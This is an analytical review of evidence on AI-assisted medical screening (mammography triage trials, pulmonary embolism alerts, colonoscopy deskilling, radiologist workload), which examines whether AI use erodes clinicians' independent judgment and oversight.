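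Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent. The cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. Both increases are about 15 per cent. The programme recalled seven more women for every additional cancer it found. The changes occurred in ordinary mammography, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points. With 3D examinations, both rates stayed about the same, and the workload still fell by almost two-thirds.

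An image that nobody reads cannot produce a detection, so all of the gain must have come from the remaining third, which two radiologists read with the AI's help. Leaving the other images unread can only have reduced the gain or left it unchanged. A programme that could afford the labour might give its readers AI support on the suspicious images and keep an unaided reader for the others. The higher detection rate supports using AI on the suspicious images, but the case for removing people from the others rests on the hours saved.

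It also seems unlikely that any woman's images went entirely unread by radiologists. Elías-Cabot's team reported that the rise in detection was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Two separate groups totalling 31,301 women would be much too small for a difference of one cancer per 1,000 to reach that level of significance. The researchers probably put the same examinations through both strategies, so radiologists would have read every image for the comparison. If so, the trial is a careful estimate of what full removal would do, and no woman has yet been affected by it.

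Those consequences include losing a way to notice when the software fails. In MASAI, a radiologist still opened every low-scoring examination and could have noticed if obvious tumours began to appear there. Under the Córdoba strategy, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. Reading a sample of the closed cases would help. MASAI's readers found about one cancer in every 5,000 low-scoring examinations. If a faulty update pushed a quarter of all cancers into that group, 5,000 examinations would contain about ten, so a modest sample could expose a failure of that size. Detecting a slight decline would take many more readings. The readers would also have to judge the sample without knowing that the AI had passed it.

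### Comparing the arrangements

Sossavi and colleagues, writing in the *European Journal of Radiology Open*, also pooled the 13 studies in their review, which cover 1.03 million examinations. Their search ended in January 2024, so the review does not include the later Córdoba trial. They divided the number of cancers detected with AI by the number detected with conventional reading, and did the same for recalls. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

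| Arrangement | Cancers detected (95% range) | Recalls (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| AI as independent reader | 0.98 (0.92 to 1.05) | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.39) |
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) |
| Concurrent reading | 1.31 (0.90 to 1.91) | No clear increase |

On these figures, triage looks like the best option. It found as many cancers as double reading, led to 11 per cent fewer recalls and removed between 44 and 70 per cent of initial readings. Using AI as an independent reader can remove only half of those readings, and Sossavi and colleagues warn that it may merely shift work to arbitrators. The range for concurrent reading is too wide to support a conclusion.

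An organisation that chose by this table would choose the arrangement with the least independent judgment, but most of the evidence comes from simulations. Nine of the 13 studies added AI scores to old examinations that people had already judged, then calculated what would have happened under a new rule. These nine include every study of triage except MASAI and every study of AI as an independent reader except ScreenTrustCAD.

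Simulations are good at showing how the errors of people and software overlap, but they cannot show anchoring, automation bias or fading attention, because the readers in them never saw the AI's output. In a simulation, closing low-risk cases removes some false alarms and leaves every other verdict unchanged, so recalls tend to fall. In Córdoba, where radiologists read the remaining images with AI support, recalls rose by about 15 per cent. In MASAI they rose by 8 per cent, although that could be due to chance. Radiologists evidently changed how they read when they used AI, and a simulation based on their old verdicts could not have predicted the size of that change.

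### EDITH and the order of reading

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is the largest trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening. Recruitment started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites and nearly 700,000 women, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). The £10 million programme will run for the next three years. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the same scale. Fiona Gilbert, who led CADET II, is one of the trial's leaders. At least one radiologist will read every image.

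Whether that reader is blind to the AI depends on the group. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), describes three:

- In the comparison group, two people read each examination without AI.
- In the second group, one person reads first, and the AI then looks for cancers that this person may have missed. The AI replaces the second reader, and its output does not exist for the first reader at the time of judging.
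- In the third group, the AI first rates the likelihood of cancer as low or high. One person reads the low-rated images and two read the high-rated ones, all with the AI's decision available to them.

Disagreements about recall and all images that the AI rates very highly go to arbitration. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. That presumably refers to disputed or suspicious cases, because it seems that only one person reads an image if the AI rates it low and that person passes it as normal.

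EDITH's centres assign women to groups by clinic day, and each centre uses all three arrangements with one AI product. Products differ between centres, so the trial covers several, whereas MASAI tested one. But like MASAI's radiologists, EDITH's readers will still do some of their work without AI, which may again keep them in better practice than a full rollout would.

According to the registry entry, the researchers will compare each AI group with the comparison group. Comparing the two AI groups with each other could reveal more about independent judgment. For images that the AI would rate low, both groups use one human reader and an AI assessment, and disagreements go to arbitration. The main difference is whether the reader sees the AI's assessment before judging. Because the AI's rating depends on the image and not on the group, the women in this comparison would be as similar as randomisation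 can make them.

Each group in EDITH should have about 220,000 women. If the trial's software sorts their images as MASAI's did, readers would find about 200 cancers per group among the low-rated images. That would be enough to detect whether seeing the AI's low rating first makes readers miss a quarter or more of the cancers they would otherwise catch, but not a much smaller effect. The researchers already plan to study reader behaviour, including time on task and the length of reading batches, so they may be able to see attention slipping before it shows up in missed cancers.

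EDITH's first results will need to be read as carefully as MASAI's sensitivity figure. The main analysis tests for a difference of at least one detected cancer per 1,000 women and allows up to two additional recalls per 1,000. It will take place before the interval cancers are known, because collecting that data will take about three more years. In MASAI, detection rose by far more than interval cancers fell. If the NHS decided on detection and recalls alone, it could remove readers before learning how many cancers the new arrangement had missed. Zhang reports that the health service will change its procedures only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice, which seems to require waiting for the interval cancer data.

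Waiting will be difficult if staff remain scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Another trial registered with ISRCTN is testing a way to use AI without removing either reader. Two people read every examination as usual, and neither sees the results from the AI, a product called Mia, which appear only at arbitration. This keeps both independent judgments and may catch cancers that both people missed, but it saves no initial readings.

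## What happened to independent reading in routine use

Researchers decide how people read in a trial, but in everyday work radiologists choose their own tools, managers change thresholds, and habits form over years. The evidence on routine use comes from breast screening in Germany and Denmark, scans for blood clots in American hospitals, and colonoscopy in Poland and Norway. None of it comes from a firm that set out to cut costs, though staff were short or demand was rising in several of these places. The main comparisons are also observational, so other changes may explain some of the differences.

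### Tags before the reading, alerts after it

The German study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. A program made by the company Vara rated every examination, but radiologists saw its ratings only if they opened Vara's viewer. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

The viewer presented AI advice either before or after the radiologist's own reading. About 57 per cent of examinations got a "normal" tag, which appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. This tag can anchor the radiologist's judgment. The most suspicious 1.5 per cent got a safety net, an alert that appeared only after the radiologist had judged the case normal. It marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The safety net works as a second reader, but only for a few cases.

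At least one of the two readers submitted their report through the viewer for 260,739 women, whom Eisemann and colleagues call the AI group. The safety net produced these results:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI's rating was high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| The radiologist judged the case normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 |
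| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

In the other 1,726 triggered cases, the radiologist had not passed the examination as normal, so no alert was needed. Radiologists who saw an alert rejected it slightly more often than they accepted it, so they were not simply obeying the software. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38 per cent had cancer, compared with about 15 per cent of all recalled women in the AI group.

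The 204 cancers made up 12 per cent of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That claim may be too strong, because every examination also had another reader, who could have flagged some of the same cases. It is not yet known how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

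The safety net took little of the radiologists' time. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations and 30 seconds on those for which the AI made no confident prediction. If each alert added the difference, the 2,233 alerts added about 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes for each cancer found, not counting consensus meetings and further tests. Radiologists using the older computer-aided detection had to review marks after nearly every case, which made the second look time-consuming. The German software prompted a second look at fewer than one examination in a hundred. Judging before seeing the AI's answer therefore adds much less work if alerts are rare.

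It does not save reading time, though, because the radiologist still has to do the full first reading. The saving came from the "normal" tags. Radiologists spent a mean of 39 seconds on tagged examinations (median 16), compared with a mean of 67 seconds on untagged ones. Some of that gap must be because the tagged images were easier to read. The researchers could not time the readers who worked without the viewer, so nobody knows how long the same images would have taken without a tag.

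The tags also made the safety net less independent than it looks, because a radiologist who opened an untagged examination already knew that the AI had not been confident it was normal. In the AI group, screening found cancer in about 16 of every 1,000 untagged examinations and in about one of every 8,000 tagged ones. A missing tag was therefore a strong hint that cancer was more likely, even before the radiologist could see an alert.

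### The viewer that radiologists chose

Radiologists could choose a viewer separately for each examination. Feedback sessions showed that some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, where a separate list let them go through these cases quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues call this "reading behavior bias". It left the AI group with a larger share of easy cases. In that group, 59 per cent of examinations had a "normal" rating, compared with 53 per cent in the control group.

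Radiologists switched for mostly practical reasons, and no manager seems to have told them to. Enlarging all four images at once is useful for a suspicious case, and Vara's viewer initially could not do it. Consensus meetings also ran more smoothly when everyone had annotated the images in the same software.

These radiologists kept the feature that saved them time but gave up the one that checked their work, because the safety net could not alert anyone who was using other software. In the control group, 3,140 examinations had ratings high enough to trigger it. If alerts had led to cancer diagnoses as often as they did in the AI group, they would have produced about 160 more diagnoses. This is a rough estimate, and some of those women were in the control group because their radiologists seldom used Vara. Still, it shows how small decisions about convenience can remove a check without anyone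 intending to.

Because of the switching, the researchers also had to change their planned analysis. They gave more weight to comparable examinations, matching on the pair of readers and on whether the AI had rated the case normal. After adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. So the package as a whole probably helped, even if one part made some readers less attentive.

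### Cancers behind a "normal" tag

If the tags made radiologists careless, they should have found fewer cancers among the tagged examinations. The software also rated the control group's images, so the counts Eisemann and colleagues published allow a comparison that they did not make. The comparison is imperfect because some control-group readers had seen the AI's rating in the worklist before they switched to other software.

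| Examinations that the AI rated normal | At least one reader used the AI viewer | Neither reader used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus meeting | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Among the tagged examinations, readers found cancer about 45 per cent less often when at least one of them used the AI viewer. They found 20 cancers in the AI group, and would have found 36 at the control group's rate.

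The numbers are very small. Chance alone would produce a gap this large perhaps 5 to 7 per cent of the time, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a fall of about 70 per cent. The radiologists were also not randomly assigned to viewing software. Someone who noticed a possible tumour on a tagged image might have switched to the other software to examine it, and that cancer would then have been counted in the control group.

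The table's other rows show that the share of images sent to consensus meetings was about the same in both groups, and the recall rate was slightly higher with the AI. Both rates should have been lower with the AI if readers had passed tagged images with little scrutiny, or if they had switched viewers after noticing something suspicious. These results make chance, or differences between the clinics, a more plausible explanation than the cancer counts alone would.

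On the other hand, the comparison may understate the effect of the tags, partly because some control-group readers had seen them. Another reason is that only one reader used the AI viewer for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. If the other reader had not seen the tag, they could have caught a cancer that their colleague overlooked because of it. When both readers used the viewer, they saw the same tag and so lost some of the independence that double reading is meant to provide. Counting the cancers separately for examinations with one and two AI-aided readers would be a useful test, although 20 cancers are too few to settle much.

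Even if the tags caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net helped them find far more, so a manager looking at totals would have little reason to worry. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the tagged images, the detection rate was still 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15 per cent lower.

### Five years of flagged blood clots

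PRAIM took place while radiologists were still getting used to the software, and Eisemann and colleagues expect that the radiologists' behaviour may change. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed radiologists for longer. Their study covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at eight American hospital sites between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung arteries. The sites introduced an AI system at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

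When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. A grey indicator means that it has found nothing. For the typical radiologist, 99.7 per cent of the alerts arrived after the scan was already open, so although the design resembles concurrent reading, some radiologists may have reached an opinion before the alert appeared. The system did not make them record that opinion, so the final reports do not show whether the radiologist or the AI found the clot first.

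In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the AI's positive findings. The rate fell to about 12 per cent by the second year and then stayed roughly level. When the AI found nothing, radiologists diagnosed a clot in only 2 or 3 per cent of cases throughout. The fall in rejections is the best long-run evidence so far that people agree with an AI more the longer they use it.

Each radiologist also read more of these scans on average, up from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. This doesn't mean their total workload doubled, because even 10 scans a month is a small part of most radiologists' work. The hospitals may have concentrated the scans among fewer people, as the data included 309 radiologists before the AI arrived and 187 afterwards. Demand was growing too, from about 300 scans a month in 2013 to at least 1,200 by late 2020.

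Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the AI improved workflow without making decisions worse, partly because the average time to a diagnosis barely changed, from 3.6 hours before the AI to 3.7 afterwards. But they measured this from when a doctor ordered the scan, so it includes the wait for the scanner and for a radiologist. Radiologists could spend half as long looking at the images without noticeably changing that average.

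The paper also describes patient mortality as roughly unchanged. That is fair for deaths within a year, which went from 11.7 to 11.8 per cent, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent, a difference too large to be chance. The increase is not evidence that the AI harmed anyone, because the patients were also different. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56 to 75 per cent, and the later period included the pandemic.

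Mortality is a poor test of the radiologists' judgment in any case. The AI flags about 11 per cent of scans, so a fall in rejections from 30 to 12 per cent of those flags changes the diagnosis on roughly two scans in a hundred. If one in a hundred of those changed diagnoses led to a death, overall mortality would rise by 0.02 percentage points, far too little for this study to detect.

### Learning or growing deference

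Radiologists may have rejected fewer flags because they learned that the AI was usually right. They could have learned this from patients' later test results or by looking again at scans where they had disagreed with it. In that case, agreeing more often would have made them better at their work. Alternatively, they may have stopped checking as carefully and let the AI decide. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations and add that, whether or not radiologists learned, hospitals may encourage agreement because it reduces the risk of being sued for a missed diagnosis.

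The rejection rate cannot distinguish between learning and deference, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 12 of every 100 flags are false.

| | False flags rejected, out of 12 | Correct flags rejected, out of 88 | All flags rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Second year, if they deferred more | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Radiologists who have learned still catch most of the AI's 12 false alarms. Those who have deferred to it accept eight of them, so eight patients may take blood thinners for clots they do not have. The hospital's agreement figures would be the same in both cases.

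To distinguish learning from deference, researchers would need to know which flags were correct. A panel of specialists could reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's output or the original report. If the radiologists had learned, they would still reject false flags about as often as before. The panel should also read some scans with no flag, since deference could make radiologists miss clots that the AI had missed. A more direct measure would be to delay the alert on a random sample of scans until the radiologist had saved a verdict, then track the accuracy of those verdicts over several years.

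Researchers would also have to follow the same people. The average radiologist was active in the data for the equivalent of less than two years, so some of the change may have come from newcomers replacing sceptics. Differences between radiologists remained large. Among the most sceptical, rejection rates fell from about 65 to 30 per cent in the first two years, then rose to about 50 per cent by the fifth. For the median radiologist, the rate fell from about 20 per cent to zero. But the median radiologist read only five or six of these scans a month and would have seen about seven flags a year. With so few flags, many people would reject none even if they were checking carefully.

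The rate of diagnosis is hard to reconcile with either explanation. If radiologists had simply started accepting flags that they used to reject, they should have diagnosed about two more clots per 100 scans. Yet they diagnosed clots in 10.1 per cent of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3 per cent afterwards, with no visible shift during the rollout. Monthly rates vary enough to hide some of the expected increase. Rejections could also have fallen without any change in radiologists' behaviour if the software produced fewer false flags over time or the mix of patients changed.

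An auditor who saw only how often radiologists agreed with the AI would learn little about how closely they examined its findings. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of the alerts to see the AI's evidence agreed with 91 per cent of its positive findings. Agreement was about 81 per cent both among those who rarely looked at the evidence and among those who looked most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who rarely looked bypassed the AI, while those who looked most often examined its findings closely.

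Later scans provide only limited evidence of who was right. Only 3.8 per cent of patients returned within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had rejected a flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second in 31 per cent of cases. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes, but new clots could also have formed between scans. Treatment can also dissolve clots, so a clear second scan does not prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists to estimate how the AI affects diagnostic skill and patients' health.

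### Denmark widens single reading

In the American hospitals, independent judgment may have weakened even though the number of readers per scan stayed the same. The Capital Region of Denmark openly removed one of its two readers for most mammograms. Until November 2021, two radiologists read every screening mammogram there without seeing each other's verdicts. Since then, Transpara, the software used in MASAI, has scored each mammogram, and one radiologist reads those with low scores, which make up about 70 per cent according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. Two radiologists still read the rest, but they can now see the AI's marks.

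Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, writes in slides for a medical conference that its main goal was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable (*Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2026). The region was short of breast radiologists and had more older women to screen. It first tested the idea in a simulation with 114,421 past examinations. Letting the AI make every decision would have produced nearly three times as many false alarms at the same sensitivity. A version in which the AI decided only the lowest- and highest-risk cases did about as well as the radiologists. The programme adopted a more cautious arrangement than either, because a radiologist still sees every woman's images.

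In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened in the year or so before the change with those screened in the 11 months after it.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers detected | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Invasive share of the cancers detected | 84.9% | 79.6% |
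| Median time since previous screening | 845 days | 993 days |

The programme saved 38,977 of 116,492 readings, or 33.5 per cent. Cancer detection also rose, but the women in the AI period had waited about five months longer since their previous screening, which gave tumours more time to grow. The longer wait probably does not explain the whole increase, because Vejborg's slides compare women with similar intervals and show higher detection with AI in all three groups. The difference was statistically significant only among women who had waited 28 to 32 months, for whom detection rose from 0.64 to 0.96 per cent.

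At least part of the drop in recalls may have been a return to normal. The recall rate just before the change was unusually high, at 3.09 per cent. In the previous screening round it was 2.5 per cent, almost the same as with AI.

The programme also expanded single reading soon after introducing it. At first, only examinations scoring up to 5 out of 10 went to one radiologist. On 3 May 2022, less than six months later, the programme raised the limit to 7. It could see the saved readings immediately, but it could not yet know whether interval cancers had increased, because no woman screened under the new system had completed a two-year follow-up.

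One would expect independent reading to shrink this way in an organisation that is short of staff. The decision may still have been right. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* quotes an editorial by two American radiologists who warn that higher detection may not reduce interval cancers. The study followed women for at least 180 days, which is too short to count the cancers that everyone missed. In February 2026, more than four years after the change, Vejborg's slides still listed interval cancers as the next thing to study. Until those results arrive, the Danish evidence alone cannot show whether independent reading was eroded or justifiably replaced. MASAI, which gave an even larger share of examinations to a single reader, found no clear rise in interval cancers, so justified replacement seems more likely.

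The remaining reader still found cancers in low-risk examinations. Among 53,438 such examinations up to the end of 2022, radiologists recalled 215 women, 14 of whom had cancer. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous mammogram. The radiologists caught them because they could compare the two sets of images, while the AI had only the current one. This extra evidence makes the radiologists' errors less correlated with the AI's.

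That advantage may not last. The German software already uses earlier images where they exist, and once the Danish system does too, its errors will probably overlap more with the radiologists' errors. An organisation will then find it harder to justify paying for the remaining human reading of low-risk images.

As in MASAI, the 14 cancers may understate what a fully independent reader would find, because someone reading an examination alone can infer that the software gave it a low score. The two readers of a higher-risk examination may still not see each other's assessments, but both can now consult the same software marks. If the software marks the wrong area or marks nothing, it can mislead both readers.

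### Doctors on days without AI

Independent judgment is useful only if the person can still judge well without help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested this at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the study, an AI marked possible growths on the screen during the examination. As part of a separate trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

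The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

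Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are the most likely to become cancerous, did not change. If doctors did become less observant, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline in their detection.

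In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, objects that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas for that reason alone. The increase was steeper than these figures show, because 1,382 excludes the first 100 procedures at each centre. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months and suggests that they may just have changed their habits. Sánchez adds that the two periods fell in different seasons.

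These objections make it hard to attribute the result to the AI, but it is still relevant to organisations under cost pressure. Many of them buy AI to handle more cases, so their staff will face new software and a heavier workload at the same time. If the combination makes unaided judgment worse, the human check becomes weaker whichever of the two is the cause.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in how often doctors detected a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away.

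| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they first used it. Without adjustment for differences between patients, the results for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. On those figures, a fall as large as the central Polish estimate of 31 per cent is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The evidence on less experienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura's team in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors naturally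 improve over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital whose system breaks down for a few months, but it is less reassuring for oversight, because the people who are supposed to check an AI have to do so while they are using it.

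The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they had regular days without AI throughout. Either such sessions, which MASAI's radiologists also had, were not enough to keep the doctors in practice, or something other than the AI caused the decline. A trial could distinguish between these explanations by randomly giving AI to some doctors and not others, keeping their workloads equal, and testing both groups without it at regular intervals.

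## Studies of clinicians' workload and where the saved time goes

The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI were also doing many more colonoscopies, so their workload could explain the drop in detection. If a heavy workload alone weakens judgment, an AI that saves time could in principle strengthen the human check. But that depends on whether clinicians use the saved time to rest and look more carefully, or to take on more cases.

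### Busier shifts, more errors

Hospital studies mostly find that radiologists make more mistakes on busy shifts. Ivanovic's team studied neuroradiologists, who read scans of the brain and spine, using quality records of 564 patients from 2014 to 2020 (AuntMinnie, *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume*). For each examination with an error, the team randomly selected up to two without one, matched by radiologist and type of scan (Medical Xpress, 2023). Errors were more common when the radiologist had more examinations to read that shift. Because of the matching, this result can't be explained by careless radiologists working the busier shifts.

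The readings with errors had also taken longer, presumably because difficult scans take more time and are easier to get wrong. An auditor therefore can't tell from the time spent on a single case whether someone read it carefully.

Quality records for the same years at a large American academic centre show that neuroradiologists made 1.59 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts of up to 26 examinations, and 2.58 on busier shifts. Over 90 per cent of all the errors mattered clinically. The true gap may be smaller, because 26 was chosen as the cut-off that best separates the two rates, which tends to exaggerate the difference. The records also include only the errors that somebody noticed.

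In *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, Hanna and colleagues examined a much larger set, 2.9 million examinations read remotely for a teleradiology company. They linked each major discrepancy in a 2015 quality database to the radiologist's shift. According to Health Imaging, shift length and volume both affected the discrepancy rate, but the number of consecutive days worked made no significant difference. Teleradiologists read more overnight and urgent scans than most hospital radiologists, but work in quieter surroundings.

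Being rushed within a shift may also matter. Radiology Business reports that Wildman-Tobriner's team counted the CT scans trainees read within half an hour before or after each scan, and that this number had a significant effect on the likelihood of a discrepancy. The trainees' average weekend shift had grown from about 58 scans in 2011 to about 75 in 2015.

None of these researchers randomly assigned workloads, and busy shifts may also bring sicker patients and more interruptions. But the findings point the same way in three quite different settings.

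### Reading the batch backwards

Psychologists have found that people searching for rare targets miss more of them as time passes, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Wartime radar operators, for example, began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. If breast screening readers tire in the same way, two people who read a batch of mammograms in the same order will both pay least attention to the last ones. Tiredness would then make their errors more correlated, even if neither saw the other's verdict.

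In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested the nearly free remedy of having the two readers go through each batch in opposite orders. At 46 English centres, software randomly assigned 37,688 batches, covering almost 1.2 million women, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The median batch contained 35 women.

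Reversing the order made no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88 per cent of women when they read in opposite orders and in 0.87 per cent when they read in the same order, and they disagreed equally often. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the uncertainty range narrowly excludes a gain that large. The result was the same at the 16 centres where the software hid the first reader's decision, so conformity between the readers doesn't explain the lack of a difference.

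Readers seem to have lost little vigilance to begin with. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to follow readers as they assessed up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. They counted only first readers' decisions, which a colleague's verdict could not have influenced.

| Position since the last break | Mean time per woman | Women the reader wanted to recall |
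|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.7 seconds | 4.66% |
| 100th woman | 60.6 seconds | 3.69% |
| 200th woman | 55.1 seconds | 3.24% |

Readers became a quarter faster and raised fewer false alarms, while the share of cancers they caught did not change significantly. The total used to calculate that share includes cancers diagnosed in the three years after screening, many of which the readers had missed.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women was less favourable, finding that radiologists' cancer detection fell by a statistically significant 5 per cent over the first 100 cases after a break. The English estimate is similar, however. Each additional five women multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, which lowers the odds by about 4 per cent over 100 women, with a range from an 11 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. The English results are therefore about as consistent with a small decline as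 with no decline.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both England and Norway become more reluctant to recall women as a session goes on. In England this mostly reduced recalls of healthy women, but in Norway, where readers spent less time on each case, they may also have missed some cancers as a result.

The English results are compatible with the hospital studies because they compare early and late cases within a session, while the hospital studies compare quiet shifts with busy ones. English readers also set their own pace and chose when to stop. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment with 22 airport baggage screeners, whose performance declined little over time at low and medium workloads but did decline at high ones. A manager who imposed a faster pace on mammography readers would remove one of the conditions that may have kept them accurate.

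So independent judgment can survive long stretches of repetitive work. But none of these studies involved AI, and they can't show whether overloaded readers would rely more on an AI's answer. The short experiments on time pressure suggest they might.

### Faster reading

It is hard to establish that AI saves radiologists time. *AI Adoption, Adaptation, and Workforce Sustainability in Medical Imaging*, a 2026 review, links AI to shorter reading or reporting times in 37 of 69 studies. But a count of favourable studies gives little indication of how much time AI saves. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, describe an earlier review in which about two-thirds of the studies that measured time found a reduction, but pooling the comparable studies showed no significant effect. More than half of the studies in that review had actual or potential conflicts of interest.

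Time savings can vary between clinicians. In a 2026 experiment, Lemke's team at the Technical University of Munich had five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Three of the five got faster, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds a case, and four felt more confident. No product consistently improved accuracy, and some radiologists did worse with some products on nodules or fluid around the lungs because of extra false alarms.

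At that rate, a radiologist who reads 100 chest X-rays a day would save between 10 and 28 minutes. The experiment couldn't show how a hospital would use that time, and all five readers had at most six years' experience. But the readers became faster and more confident without becoming more accurate, which is worrying for oversight because radiologists who feel surer of their answers have less reason to spend the saved time checking them.

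Few radiologists report that AI has much reduced their overall workload. Most respondents to a survey by the European Society of Radiology (ESR) had seen no practical reduction. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* surveyed the heads of all British radiology departments. Of the departments using AI to help interpret images, 13 per cent said it had reduced their workload and 15 per cent said it had increased it. The rest saw no change. These answers are impressions, and some departments had only just installed the software, but they cast doubt on the idea that radiologists already have saved time they could use for independent reading.

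### More AI and more images

In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024), Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists in China in 2023 and linked AI use to both burnout and reading more images. Radiologists who regularly used AI to interpret images read a median of 131 a day, compared with 100 for the others, and worked 45 hours a week, compared with 40.

AI may not have caused the difference. Nearly four-fifths of the AI users worked in top-tier hospitals, compared with fewer than half of the others, and those hospitals are probably busier anyway. Weighting the two groups to make them more alike shrank the gap to 120 images against 112. But the weighting also adjusted for workload. If hospitals give radiologists more images because AI has made them faster, that adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

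After weighting, 40.9 per cent of radiologists who used AI met the definition of burnout, compared with 38.6 per cent of non-users. Those who used AI more often had higher odds of burnout, and the association was stronger among radiologists with heavy workloads or a low opinion of AI. The difference is small, and a survey at one point in time can't establish whether using AI causes exhaustion or exhausted radiologists are more likely to use it.

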